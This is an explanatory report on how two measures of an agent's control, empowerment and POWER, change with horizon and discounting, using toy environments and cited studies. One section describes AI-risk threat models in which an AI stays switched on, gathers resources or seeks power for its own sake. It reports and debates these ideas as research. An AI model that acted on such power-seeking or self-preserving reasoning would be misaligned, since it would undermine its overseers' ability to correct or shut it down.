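# How Measures of an AI Agent's Control and Power Depend on Horizon and Discounting

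## Agents, discounting and the two measures of control

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that chooses actions and so affects what happens to it next, such as a robot, a game-playing program or an animal. An agent has more influence over its future in some situations than in others. A person with savings can do more next year than the same person in debt, and a chess player with only one legal move has almost no influence. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have proposed formulas, called control measures in this report, that score how much an agent could influence its future from a given state. The two main ones are empowerment, which comes from information theory, and POWER, which comes from reinforcement learning theory and is capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word. Both require choosing a timescale, which is how far ahead influence counts, and changing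 the timescale can change which of two situations scores higher.

### States, actions and discounting

The usual setting for both measures is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. In Pac-Man, the state is the whole game screen, the actions are the directions the player can choose, and the transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next screen. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Some states are dead ends that the agent can never leave, such as a finished game or being permanently switched off.

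To give the agent a goal, a designer adds a reward function, which attaches a number to each state or step. The agent then needs some way to compare a reward now with a reward later, and the standard device is the discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 to 1. (Some papers call it the discount rate.) If r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁, r₂ and so on are the ones that follow, the agent's total, called its return, is

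r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes an agent with γ near zero as short-sighted. It adds that γ below 1 keeps the discounted sum of rewards finite when a task never ends and the rewards are bounded. A task with a fixed last step does not need discounting and can use γ = 1.

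*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) classes the discount factor γ as part of the objective, and a small example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why. An agent chooses between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.1 the right branch is worth 4.5, so the left is better. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 12.5, so the right is better. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 4.5 again, because the final loss is discounted only slightly and cancels most of the gain. With the same rewards, the best choice changes twice as γ rises, at about 0.28 and 0.72, so making an agent more patient does not always push its decision in one direction.

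People often convert γ into a number of steps, called the effective horizon, with the formula 1/(1−γ). The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to this value. At γ = 0.5 the effective horizon is 2 steps, and at γ = 0.99 it is 100.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight on a reward 10 steps away | Share of all weight inside the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 65% |
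| 0.95 | 20 | 0.60 | 64% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 63% |

The last column gives a reason to treat the effective horizon as a rule of thumb. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) also calls it that. When γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, but more than a third of the total weight lies beyond that point, and a reward 200 steps away still counts for about 13% of its value.

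The horizon is also measured in steps, and a step can be any length of time. A hundred steps last a tenth of a second for a controller that acts every millisecond, and more than three months for an agent that acts once a day. γ therefore determines a horizon in clock time only when the length of a step is known.

### What the two measures count

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a single standard for which situations any creature or robot should prefer, without a new scoring rule for each task. They started from a pattern they saw in many places: high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money lets a person take up more activities, and good Othello players try, other things equal, to keep many moves available.

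N-step empowerment measures an agent's control by the largest amount of information, in bits, that its choice of n actions can pass to what it senses after the last one. This is the most that someone could learn about the choice from that final sensation alone, and it doesn't depend on reward. If a hundred different action sequences all lead to the same sensation, the sensation reveals nothing about which one the agent chose, and the agent has no control. If the agent can reliably bring about either of two sensations that it can tell apart, it has two futures to choose from.

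*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines POWER, a measure based on a view from philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent's POWER in a state is the average return it would get from there by acting optimally for each of many randomly drawn reward functions. This average is rescaled so that different discount factors are comparable, and it excludes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. POWER depends heavily on the reward prior, the distribution from which the reward functions are drawn. For example, if the prior only ever rewards one particular dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER.

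Both measures concern what an agent could do, and an agent can have a lot of control without using any. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hiker on a peak, who has control because trails lead down on every side. The hiker exerts that control by walking down one of the trails, but in doing so leaves the position that made the choice possible.

### Why the question arises

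Much of the interest comes from worries about advanced AI. The older argument treats control as a means to other goals. An AI with almost any goal has some reason to stay switched on, hold resources and keep its options open, because doing so helps it achieve that goal. The literature calls this instrumental convergence.

Some threat models involve an AI that pursues control for its own sake. Training might produce such an AI if developers keep rewarding a system for completing tasks and gaining power keeps helping it complete them. The system could then come to seek power even when doing so doesn't help with a task. Competition might also produce such an AI, if systems that devote everything to growing their influence outlast those that use some of it for other things.

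If an AI's only goal is control, it matters whether "as much control as possible" has a definite meaning. Sceptics doubt that it does. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that the idea of instrumental convergence is partly right but proves that no relevant notion of power can rank every set of options without information about the agent's final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects instead that the existing arguments fail to show that AI agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

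Agents whose only goal is control already exist in small worlds. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one in Crafter, a Minecraft-style survival game, using an estimate of the agent's own empowerment as its only reward. It gathered wood, built a crafting table, made tools and learned to dodge or kill zombies. In a typical run it completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, although it received no reward for them. Early in training, it also built a kind of house out of plants and tables when enemies were nearby.

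The researchers chose to measure the agent's empowerment over its inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst, because full control over health includes the ability to lower it. They also had to choose a timescale, which involved setting more than one number.

### Three places where time enters

The first is the measurement horizon, which is how far into the future the control measure extends. It is n for n-step empowerment and γ for POWER. Another form of empowerment replaces the fixed n with a discount factor, and Ji, Levine and colleagues write that in this form "the discount factor sets the timescale of the empowerment".

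The accumulation discount appears only when someone turns a control measure into a reward. The agent then collects a control score at every step, and those scores have to be added up somehow. Ji and colleagues define the policy they are after as the one that maximises the expected value of

E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …

where E(s₀) is the empowerment of the first state, E(s₁) that of the next, and so on. This γ sits outside the measure. It settles how much control held later is worth compared with control held now, while the measurement horizon settles what counts as control in the first place.

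The two timescales can differ widely, so two agents that are both "maximising empowerment" can behave differently. An agent with a measurement horizon of 5 steps and an accumulation discount of 0.99 does best by spending the next hundred steps or so in places that leave many options open over the following five steps. An agent with a measurement horizon of 100 steps and an accumulation discount of 0.5 does best by getting at once to a place that leaves many options open over the long run, with little regard for where it stands ten steps later.

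Papers often obscure the difference between the two discounts by using one letter for both. The formulas in *The Geometry of Empowerment* have γ inside E and again outside it. The Crafter work lists the two discounts separately in its tables of training details but sets them equal, at 0.95 in Crafter (an effective horizon of 20 steps) and 0.99 in the simulated robotics tasks. Because the values are equal, the results cannot show which discount is responsible for a given behaviour. By contrast, *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) writes the discount inside the measure as λ, keeps γ for the ordinary reinforcement learning discount, and warns that the two "serve distinct purposes".

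Search depth is the number of steps ahead the agent can compute when it plans, so it is part of the agent's abilities, not its goal. A chess program that looks eight moves ahead but scores only the final result has a shallow search, yet it does not discount later rewards. Another program might work out every consequence of its actions and then apply γ = 0.5, which gives reward at each step half the weight of reward one step earlier.

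In a forum discussion of the POWER paper's theorems, a reader suggested that an agent seeks powerful states only as far ahead as its "farsightedness" reaches. Alex Turner, the paper's lead author, replied that the word was covering two ideas, discounting and search depth. In the theorems, farsightedness is the discount factor γ, and the agent computes the best policy for its reward function at that γ, however much calculation this takes. The other idea is an agent that can only compute policies within k steps of its current state. Turner thought the reader meant this second agent, and agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for it. The reader accepted that they had confused the two ideas.

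In an example from the same discussions, a student can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and also allows a move to college afterwards. A patient student who can see the whole map, and who is equally likely to want any of the three careers, goes straight to college two times in three, because it is the direct route to two of them. A student who cannot see as far as the careers has a better reason to choose trade school, because it keeps all three open. The two students differ in how far ahead they can see, and a change in γ would not capture that difference.

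The looser usage is still common. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes γ as governing how far into the future the agent "plans", and equates γ = 0.99 with roughly 100 steps. But the paper uses value iteration, which updates its estimate of each state's value until the estimates settle. This method has no cutoff at step 100, and γ just gives later steps less weight.

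### The Hall and the Corridor

A small environment illustrates most of what follows. An agent begins at Start and can enter either the Hall or the Corridor. The Hall leads in one step to any of three dead-end rooms. The Corridor leads in one step only to a Lobby, which opens onto eight other dead-end rooms. Every move succeeds with certainty. The agent cannot turn back or wait before reaching a room, and once it enters a room it stays there forever. The environment has fifteen states, and no room is better than another without a reward function.

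Turner and colleagues compare actions by the POWER of the states they lead to. By their measure, the first move that gives the agent more control is the one that leads to the state with higher POWER, either the Hall or the Corridor. We can compare the moves by empowerment in the same way.

An agent in the Hall can choose among only three rooms on its next move, while an agent in the Corridor has no choice on its next move but a much larger one on the move after. Turner gives an everyday example of the same trade-off, in which one roommate picks tonight's ice cream shop and the other decides where they will both live next year. A shallow search can also hide the larger choice, since an agent at Start that computes only two steps ahead finds three rooms through the Hall but nothing past the Lobby through the Corridor.

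On both measures, whether the Hall or the Corridor scores higher depends on the timescale. A ranking reversal occurs when state A scores above state B at one timescale and below it at another.

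## How n-step empowerment changes with the number of steps

N-step empowerment has the simplest kind of timescale, a whole number of steps n. Raising n lets more distant options count towards the score, but they often start to count all at once, and a very large n can make the score less informative. Both effects follow from the definition, which uses two quantities from information theory, the mathematics of communication.

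### From messages to actions

Mutual information measures how much one uncertain thing reveals about another. It builds on entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a choice among k equally likely outcomes has log₂ k bits. If X is a message and Y is what arrives at the other end of the line, their mutual information is

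I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. On a perfect line none remains, so the mutual information equals H(Y). On a line that delivers only static, knowing the message doesn't help anyone predict what arrives, and the mutual information is 0.

Mutual information also depends on how often the sender uses each message. Someone who always sends the same message conveys no information, even on a perfect line. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information possible across all choices of these frequencies, so it depends only on the line.

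Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the message and a later sensation as what arrives. The n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of the channel from the next n actions to the sensor reading just after the last one:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. The distribution that achieves it serves only to measure what the agent could do.

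The formula uses only the sensor reading at step n. Klyubin and colleagues note that an action's effects could be spread over many later readings, but they chose a single reading for simplicity. That choice causes some of the strangest results at long horizons.

### Counting states, and what noise does to the count

In a deterministic world, where every action has exactly one result, n-step empowerment is log₂ of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach in n steps. Two places that produce the same sensor state count once. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the proof. The action sequence determines the final sensor state, so H(Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ) is 0 and empowerment is the maximum of H(Sₙ). This entropy is largest when all reachable sensor states are equally likely, which the agent can always arrange by picking one action sequence for each state and choosing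 among those sequences with equal probability.

Noise makes the results of different sequences overlap, and counting no longer works. The standard method is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence, compute how much its distribution of outcomes differs from the average distribution over all the sequences. The difference is the expected value of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, in bits.
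3. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2 to the power of its difference, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate of empowerment settles. The estimate is the average of the differences, weighted by the current probabilities.

Suppose an agent can reach two rooms and has three actions. One always leads to the left room, one always to the right, and one to either with equal chance. Averaged over the three actions, the outcome is an even split. Each reliable action differs from that average by 1 bit and the unreliable action by 0, so the first estimate is 0.67 bits. Each round then doubles the weight of the reliable actions relative to the unreliable one, and the estimate rises to 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94, approaching 1 bit, which corresponds to two effective options.

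In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states. They computed it at n = 3 for a taxi on a five-by-five grid, where each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Scores ran from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits, or roughly 5 to 16 effective outcomes. They were low in the corners, higher in the centre, and higher again near a waiting passenger. The passenger raised the score only when the taxi was within two cells, because two moves and a pick-up take all three steps.

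### The Hall and the Corridor

The Hall and the Corridor are deterministic, so their n-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. The Hall leads to three dead-end rooms, so it scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits at every n. The Corridor scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits at n = 1, because the agent can reach only the Lobby, and log₂ 8 = 3 bits from n = 2, because it can then reach eight rooms. The Hall therefore ranks higher at n = 1, and the Corridor ranks higher from n = 2 onward.

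If the Corridor is longer, so that the agent needs ten steps to reach the Lobby, the reversal comes at n = 11.

| n | Hall (bits) | Corridor (bits) | Ten-step corridor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 3 | 0 |
| 11 | 1.58 | 3 | 3 |

At n = 10, the ten-step corridor has zero empowerment, the same as a room the agent can never leave, however many rooms are at the far end. With a million rooms there, empowerment would still be zero at n = 10 but almost 20 bits at n = 11. Adding a discount factor replaces this cutoff with a gradual weighting.

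What happens after step n doesn't affect the score either. At n = 1, the Hall would score 1.58 bits whether its three doors led to dead ends or to three more lobbies. In the doctoral thesis *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, Anthony (2017) counts this among the measure's main weaknesses, because an agent guided by the score may enter a place with many options now and none later.

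A longer horizon can also lower the score. If the Hall's three rooms all led only to one cellar, the Hall's score would be 1.58 bits at n = 1 and 0 from n = 2 onward, because the agent would end up in the cellar whatever it did.

### Mazes and boxes

Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze. The agent could step to a neighbouring cell or stay put, and it sensed its own position. The last column of the table gives the number of cells reachable in n steps on the same kind of grid without walls, which is 2n² + 2n + 1.

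| n | Lowest score (bits) | Highest score (bits) | Cells in reach | Cells in reach with no walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 2 to 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.70 | 3 to 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 | 5.52 | about 11 to 46 | 61 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 6.41 | about 23 to 85 | 221 |

At n = 1 the map shows only which cells have walls right beside them. Salge and colleagues note that an agent in a locked room can score the same as one in an open field if the walls are one step further away. With more steps, the high scores move to cells from which the agent can quickly reach much of the maze. The gap between the best and worst cells grows from 1.32 bits at n = 1 to 2.12 bits at n = 2, then narrows to 1.91 bits at n = 10.

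Rankings can reverse in such worlds too. In one step, an agent in the middle of a sealed three-by-three room can reach five cells, counting the one it is on, while an agent far from either end of a long, narrow passage can reach three. The count for the room reaches its maximum of nine at two steps, while the count for the passage grows by two with every step. The room therefore scores higher up to n = 3, the two tie at n = 4, and the passage scores higher from n = 5.

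The same researchers also put a single box on an endless open grid. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so every cell scores 5.93 bits. A box that the agent can push and whose position it can sense raises the score nearby, because the agent can then choose both where it stands and where the box ends up. The highest score is 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of the two positions. More than five cells from the box, the score is still 5.93 bits, so an agent ten cells away that compares the cells around it has no reason to prefer any direction.

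The effect of the box also depended on whether the agent could push and sense it. A box too heavy to push lowered empowerment slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits, because it stood in the agent's way. A pushable box that the agent could not sense had no effect at any distance.

In the maze, 10-step empowerment was higher for cells with a shorter average distance to all the others. This is surprising because average distance depends on the whole maze, while n-step empowerment depends only on what lies within n steps. If the relationship held generally, an agent could learn about a world much larger than its horizon from a local calculation that takes little compute.

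Anthony tested the idea on closeness centrality, a graph theory measure that is high for a point with a short total distance to all other points. In graphs of the box world, the largest with 419,121 states, the 3-, 5- and 7-step scores were flat while the box was out of reach, so they did not distinguish between those states. Anthony calls this "blindness". Once the box was in reach, the scores rose with centrality. The flat stretch ended sooner for larger n.

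The link between empowerment and average distance is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on the world being much the same everywhere. Anthony gives the example of dozens of evenly spaced boxes. The most central place is the middle of the whole group, but an agent that can reach only the nearest box would find an equally high peak in empowerment beside each one. Empowerment can also reflect features of the world that average distance misses. Klyubin and colleagues point out that adding a predator to the maze would not change the average distances, but it could affect empowerment if being eaten left the agent with no further influence. Salge and colleagues knew of no general account of when the link holds.

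### When the horizon is too long

Making n too large can remove the differences in empowerment between states. In the ten-by-ten maze, an agent with 100 steps can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. An agent that seeks more empowerment then has no reason to prefer one cell over another.

Anthony found the same problem, called "boredom" in the thesis, in an artificial network of 400,000 points where a few points had very many links. At n = 2, the score differed among the well-connected points but not among the poorly connected ones. By n = 7, most of the well-connected points had reached the same maximum score. Anthony thinks a suitable n for a given world balances blindness and boredom.

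The flat map correctly shows that if every move is reversible and time is plentiful, no starting cell gives the agent more places to end up. Irreversible losses still matter at any horizon, which is why the Hall and the Corridor keep their different scores however large n becomes. A long horizon removes differences in how quickly the agent can reach a place, but not in whether it can reach it.

Better sensors can also make empowerment the same everywhere. Suppose the agent in the maze could also sense every action it had taken. Each of its 5ⁿ action sequences would then produce a different final reading, even those that only run into walls, and every cell would have an empowerment of log₂ 5ⁿ bits, or about 2.32 bits per step. Salge and colleagues call both cases the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which agents that know everything and can do everything find no place better than another and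 must take on limited forms to do anything meaningful. Capacity cannot exceed the entropy of the actions or the entropy of the readings. When one entropy is much smaller than the other, empowerment tends to equal the smaller one everywhere.

Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which the empowerment of a state does not converge as n grows, because it depends on whether n is odd or even. A hub with three side rooms works this way if the agent has to move at every step and each room leads only back to the hub. The hub scores 1.58 bits when n is odd, because the agent can end up in any of the three rooms, and 0 when n is even, because the agent is always back at the hub. A state that opens onto two dead ends scores 1 bit at every n, so it ranks below the hub at every odd n and above it at every even n.

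If the agent could also wait, the hub would score 2 bits at every n, which would solve the problem. Turner and colleagues suggest instead measuring the agent's influence over its whole path rather than its final state. Without a change of this kind, there may be no long-run ranking. In any finite deterministic world, the set of states the agent could be in after n + 1 steps depends only on the set after n steps. There are finitely many such sets, so one must eventually recur, and from then on the score either stays constant or cycles.

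Anthony suggests starting with the smallest n and raising it only if the agent finds nothing it can influence. This would help an agent far from the only box on a grid, but not one comparing the Hall with the Corridor. The Hall already offers three options at n = 1, so the agent would stop there and choose the Hall. Anthony also doubts that anyone could know the right n in advance, and expects it to differ between parts of the same world.

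### Committing to a sequence in advance

The definition of n-step empowerment assumes open-loop control, in which the agent picks all n actions at the start and carries them out without responding to what it senses along the way. In closed-loop control, the agent can choose each action based on what it has sensed so far.

In a deterministic world the two give the same score, because an agent that knows how the world works can predict everything it will sense. In a noisy world they can differ a great deal. For example, an agent's first step might take it at random into one of two rooms, each with a two-position switch. Up turns a lamp on in one room and off in the other, and down does the reverse. At the end, the agent senses only whether the lamp is on. If it has to choose a position before it knows which room it will be in, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever it chooses,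 so the agent's 2-step empowerment is 0. If it can look at the room first, it can control whether the lamp ends up on or off, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

Salge and colleagues report an example by Philippe Capdepuy in which feedback raised empowerment. But they expected feedback to make little difference in most settings and to require much more computation. Nearly all the work they reviewed used the open-loop version, in which the agent commits to its whole action sequence in advance. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) still uses it. As n grows, the agent commits to a longer sequence and has more observations it cannot act on. In a noisy world, part of the apparent loss of control at long horizons may therefore come from the open-loop assumption.

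### The cost of a longer horizon

An agent with k actions has kⁿ sequences of length n. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, about 10 million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. Because of this growth, researchers have often had to set the horizon by what they could compute, whatever timescale they might have preferred.

In a deterministic world, many action sequences end in the same state, so a program can keep one sequence for each state it reaches and drop the others before it looks a step further. The amount of computation then grows with the number of states, and the score is still exact. *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, describes a box-pushing puzzle in which 268 million sequences of 14 moves lead to only 229 states.

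Impoverished empowerment goes further and drops sequences that lead to different states. In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv first sort all the short sequences into a fixed number of groups with similar outcomes. They keep one sequence from each group, extend it with every short sequence, and repeat. With four actions there are about a billion sequences of 15 steps. By working in three stages of five steps and keeping 16 sequences each time, they examined only 33,792. Some of the remaining sequences led through doorways and over bridges, well beyond the reach of a single five-step stage.

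The method can also discard the wrong sequence. The Hall's three rooms and the Lobby are each two steps from Start. If the agent may keep only three sequences, the first stage gives no reason to keep the one that leads to the Lobby, and dropping that sequence also loses the eight rooms beyond. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv say that in this work they gave up scoring states and used the method to identify promising actions.

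Shah and colleagues' approach suits machines that move continuously. They treat the agent's actions as small nudges to the path the system would follow on its own, and assume that each nudge has an effect proportional to its size and that these effects add up. With some sensor noise and a limit on the agent's total effort, this becomes a problem that communications engineers already know how to solve without listing action sequences. In an experiment with two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, the horizon was 1.3 seconds, or 130 steps of 0.01 seconds. The approximation is only reliable for small departures from the uncontrolled path, and someone still has to set the horizon.

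Soft-horizon empowerment, from the same paper as the 14-move puzzle, addresses the sharp cutoff by using two horizons. The agent still chooses among sequences of n actions, but the method also accounts for where the agent could go in the next m steps. It groups sequences that lead to overlapping futures, treats each group as a strategy, and picks from each group the sequence that leaves the agent with the most control afterwards.

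Anthony and colleagues tried this in a game like Pac-Man, in which three ghosts chased a player whose only goal was to keep its empowerment high. With m = 0, which is ordinary n-step empowerment, raising n from 1 to 4 did not help the player survive, because the measure counted being caught as one more reachable state, as good as any other. With m = 1 the player survived longer, and it generally did better as m increased further.

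The choice of the second horizon, m, can also change what the agent does. In another test, a box blocked a doorway and the player had four moves. With m = 3, about half of the selected sequences cleared the doorway by pushing the box to one side, and the other half pushed the box into the doorway, still blocking it. With m = 5, 93% of the selected sequences left the box where it was and put the player next to it. From there the player could still push the box to either side, which gave it 38 reachable states (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) if it cleared the doorway straight away.

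## Empowerment with a discount factor instead of a fixed number of steps

N-step empowerment depends only on what the agent senses at step n, so an agent in a corridor leading to a million rooms can have zero empowerment if the rooms are more than n steps away. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues remove this cutoff with a discounted form of empowerment, which measures the agent's influence at a random time. Earlier times are more likely, and the discount factor γ sets how quickly the probability falls.

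### Stopping at a random time

The agent first commits to a skill z, which is a reactive policy, meaning that it chooses each action based on the current state. The agent then follows this skill, but before every step, including the first, it stops with probability 1 − γ. The probability of stopping after exactly t steps is therefore (1 − γ)γ^t, a geometric distribution. At γ = 0.9, the agent takes 9 steps on average. It stops before moving one time in ten and takes ten or more steps about one time in three.

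If s₊ is the state in which the agent stops, the probability that s₊ is some state s is

p(s₊ = s | s₀, z) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γ^t p(sₜ = s | s₀, z)

where s₀ is the starting state, sₜ is the state after t steps, and the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This distribution is the discounted state occupancy. It has the same weights as an ordinary discounted return, so the expected reward in the stopping state is 1 − γ times the return. Discounting can therefore represent either impatience or a constant chance that everything ends at the next step.

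Empowerment is now the capacity of the channel from the skill to the stopping state:

E(s₀) = max I(Z; S₊)

The maximum is over both the set of skills and how often the agent uses each one. An observer trying to work out which skill the agent chose sees only the stopping state and doesn't know how long the skill ran.

Using skills instead of action sequences matters only in noisy worlds. In the earlier example of the lamp and the two rooms, a skill can specify a switch position for each room, so the agent no longer has to guess which room it will be in. In a deterministic world, only the random stopping time changes the score.

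### The control an agent could have and the control it has

Ji and colleagues call E(s₀) potential empowerment, because it is the most control that any set of skills could give the agent from s₀. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves when the agent picks among them with equal probability. If an agent in the Hall has three skills, one for each room, the two are equal. If all three skills lead to the same room, the agent's effective empowerment is zero, but its potential empowerment is unchanged.

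Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because it requires only records of what an agent did. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures how much information an agent's current action carries about the state after a random number of steps, drawn from a geometric distribution. It tests agents built on language models in text versions of a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Removing the instruction to reason before acting reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, because the agents used less of the control that the games still offered.

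In another test, a web-browsing agent had to find a username and password and log in to a shop's administration pages. Typing a valid password scored 0.15 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored slightly below zero. Negative scores are possible because the method only approximates the true value. Typing a password has little immediate effect, so a one-step measure would probably miss most of its importance.

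An agent can have a high effective score without having useful control. In a simulated customer-service task where every model nearly always failed, Song and colleagues found that smaller models scored higher than larger ones. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid request, and the different error messages they got back counted as influence.

### How the Hall and the Corridor score

Potential empowerment depends on the state and not on the agent's habits, so it is the version to use to compare the Hall with the Corridor. In the Hall, the agent does best with one skill for each room. It stops before moving with probability 1 − γ, and the observer then learns nothing about the skill. Otherwise, with probability γ, it stops in a room, which identifies the skill and gives the observer log₂ 3 bits. The Hall's potential empowerment is therefore γ log₂ 3. Ji and colleagues prove more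 generally that a state leading in one step to any of K dead ends has potential empowerment γ log₂ K.

An agent that starts in the Corridor at step 0 is in the Lobby at step 1 whichever skill it chooses, so the choice doesn't affect its location until it reaches one of the eight rooms at step 2. The clock runs for at least two steps with probability γ², so the Corridor's score is 3γ². The table also includes the longer corridor, where the agent needs ten steps to reach the Lobby and eleven to reach a room.

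| γ | Hall (bits) | Corridor (bits) | Ten-step corridor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.43 | 2.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 1.57 | 2.94 | 2.69 |

The Hall and the Corridor tie when γ log₂ 3 = 3γ², which gives γ = (log₂ 3)/3 ≈ 0.53, or an effective horizon of about two steps. The Hall ranks higher when γ is below this value, and the Corridor when γ is above it.

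With a discount factor, the number of rooms affects where the reversal happens. The ten-step corridor overtakes the Hall at γ ≈ 0.94 if it leads to eight rooms, but at γ ≈ 0.78 if it leads to a million. With n-step empowerment, the reversal came at n = 11 in both cases. A large enough choice can now make up for a long delay, although the logarithm limits this effect because a million rooms provide less than seven times as many bits as eight.

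Discounting also helps with the hub and its three side rooms, where n-step empowerment alternated forever between 1.58 bits and 0. The agent is in a side room only after an odd number of steps, which has a total probability of γ/(1 + γ), so the hub scores γ/(1 + γ) × log₂ 3. This approaches 0.79 bits as γ approaches 1. A state that opens onto two dead ends scores γ bits, so the hub ranks higher when γ is below about 0.58 and lower when γ is larger. The ranking therefore reverses only once as γ increases, instead of alternating forever as n increases.

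The flattening at long horizons remains, but it is gradual. In the ten-by-ten maze, every cell's score approaches log₂ 100 as γ approaches 1.

### Why the score cannot exceed an average over times

Let Cₜ be the capacity when the observer sees the state after exactly t steps. In a deterministic world, this is the t-step empowerment. Discounted empowerment can never be more than the average of these capacities, weighted by the probability of stopping at each time:

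E(s₀) ≤ (1 − γ)(C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …)

To see why, suppose the observer is also told how long the clock ran. This can't make the skill harder to identify, so the mutual information stays the same or rises. The mutual information is now the average, over stopping times, of the information that the state at each time gives about the skill. The amount at time t can't exceed Cₜ, because Cₜ is calculated using the best skills for that time, while the agent has to choose one set of skills for every possible stopping time.

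The Hall and the Corridor both reach this limit, because the stopping state shows whether the agent has made its choice yet. Other states fall below it. Suppose an agent starts in room A and at each step can stay put or move between A and a neighbouring room B. From the first step onward it can be in either room, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment, so at γ = 0.5 the weighted average is 0.5 bits. Its discounted empowerment is only 0.32 bits, because an observer who finds the agent in A can't tell whether it chose to stay or didn't have time to leave.

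To reach 0.32 bits, the agent has to choose "go to B" 40% of the time and "stay in A" 60% of the time. With an even split it gets 0.31 bits. Ji and colleagues use the same numbers in a proof that a small set of equally likely skills can understate potential empowerment. A larger set solves the problem. With three copies of "stay" and two of "go", choosing equally among the five gives the 60/40 split.

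### A grid with a door

Ji and colleagues also computed potential empowerment across two eight-by-eight grids divided by walls. One grid had a door in the centre, and the other had a door in a corner. They used γ = 0.5 (an effective horizon of 2 steps) and γ = 0.95 (an effective horizon of 20 steps). The table shows where the highest scores were.

| Position of the door | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
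| Centre | At the door | At the door |
| Corner | In the middle of each side | At the door |

In the corner grid, the middle of each side scores above the door at γ = 0.5 and below it at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.5 the agent takes at most one step three times out of four, so the score depends mostly on the cells next to where it starts, and a corner probably has few of those. At γ = 0.95 the agent takes 20 steps or more over a third of the time, which is enough to reach much of the grid on either side of the wall. The experiment used only these two values of γ, so it can't show where between them the ranking reverses.

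The scores are estimates because there are too many possible skills to try them all. A policy that picks one of five actions in each cell of a five-by-five grid has 5²⁵ versions, or about 300,000 trillion. The number of possible skills depends on the number of states but, unlike the number of action sequences, not on the horizon. The researchers drew random reward functions, found the best policy for each, and used those policies as the skills. They then ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find how often the agent should use each one. Leaving out skills can't raise the score, so the estimates are lower bounds.

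### Empowerment as a radius

Ji and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why empowerment tends to be high in central places. Each skill produces a distribution over stopping states, and the distributions an agent can produce from a given state form a region. The theorem equates the agent's potential empowerment with the radius of that region.

The radius is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D(p‖q), which measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q. It is the average of log(p/q) under p. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes this same divergence for each action sequence. D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) can differ, so the divergence isn't an ordinary distance.

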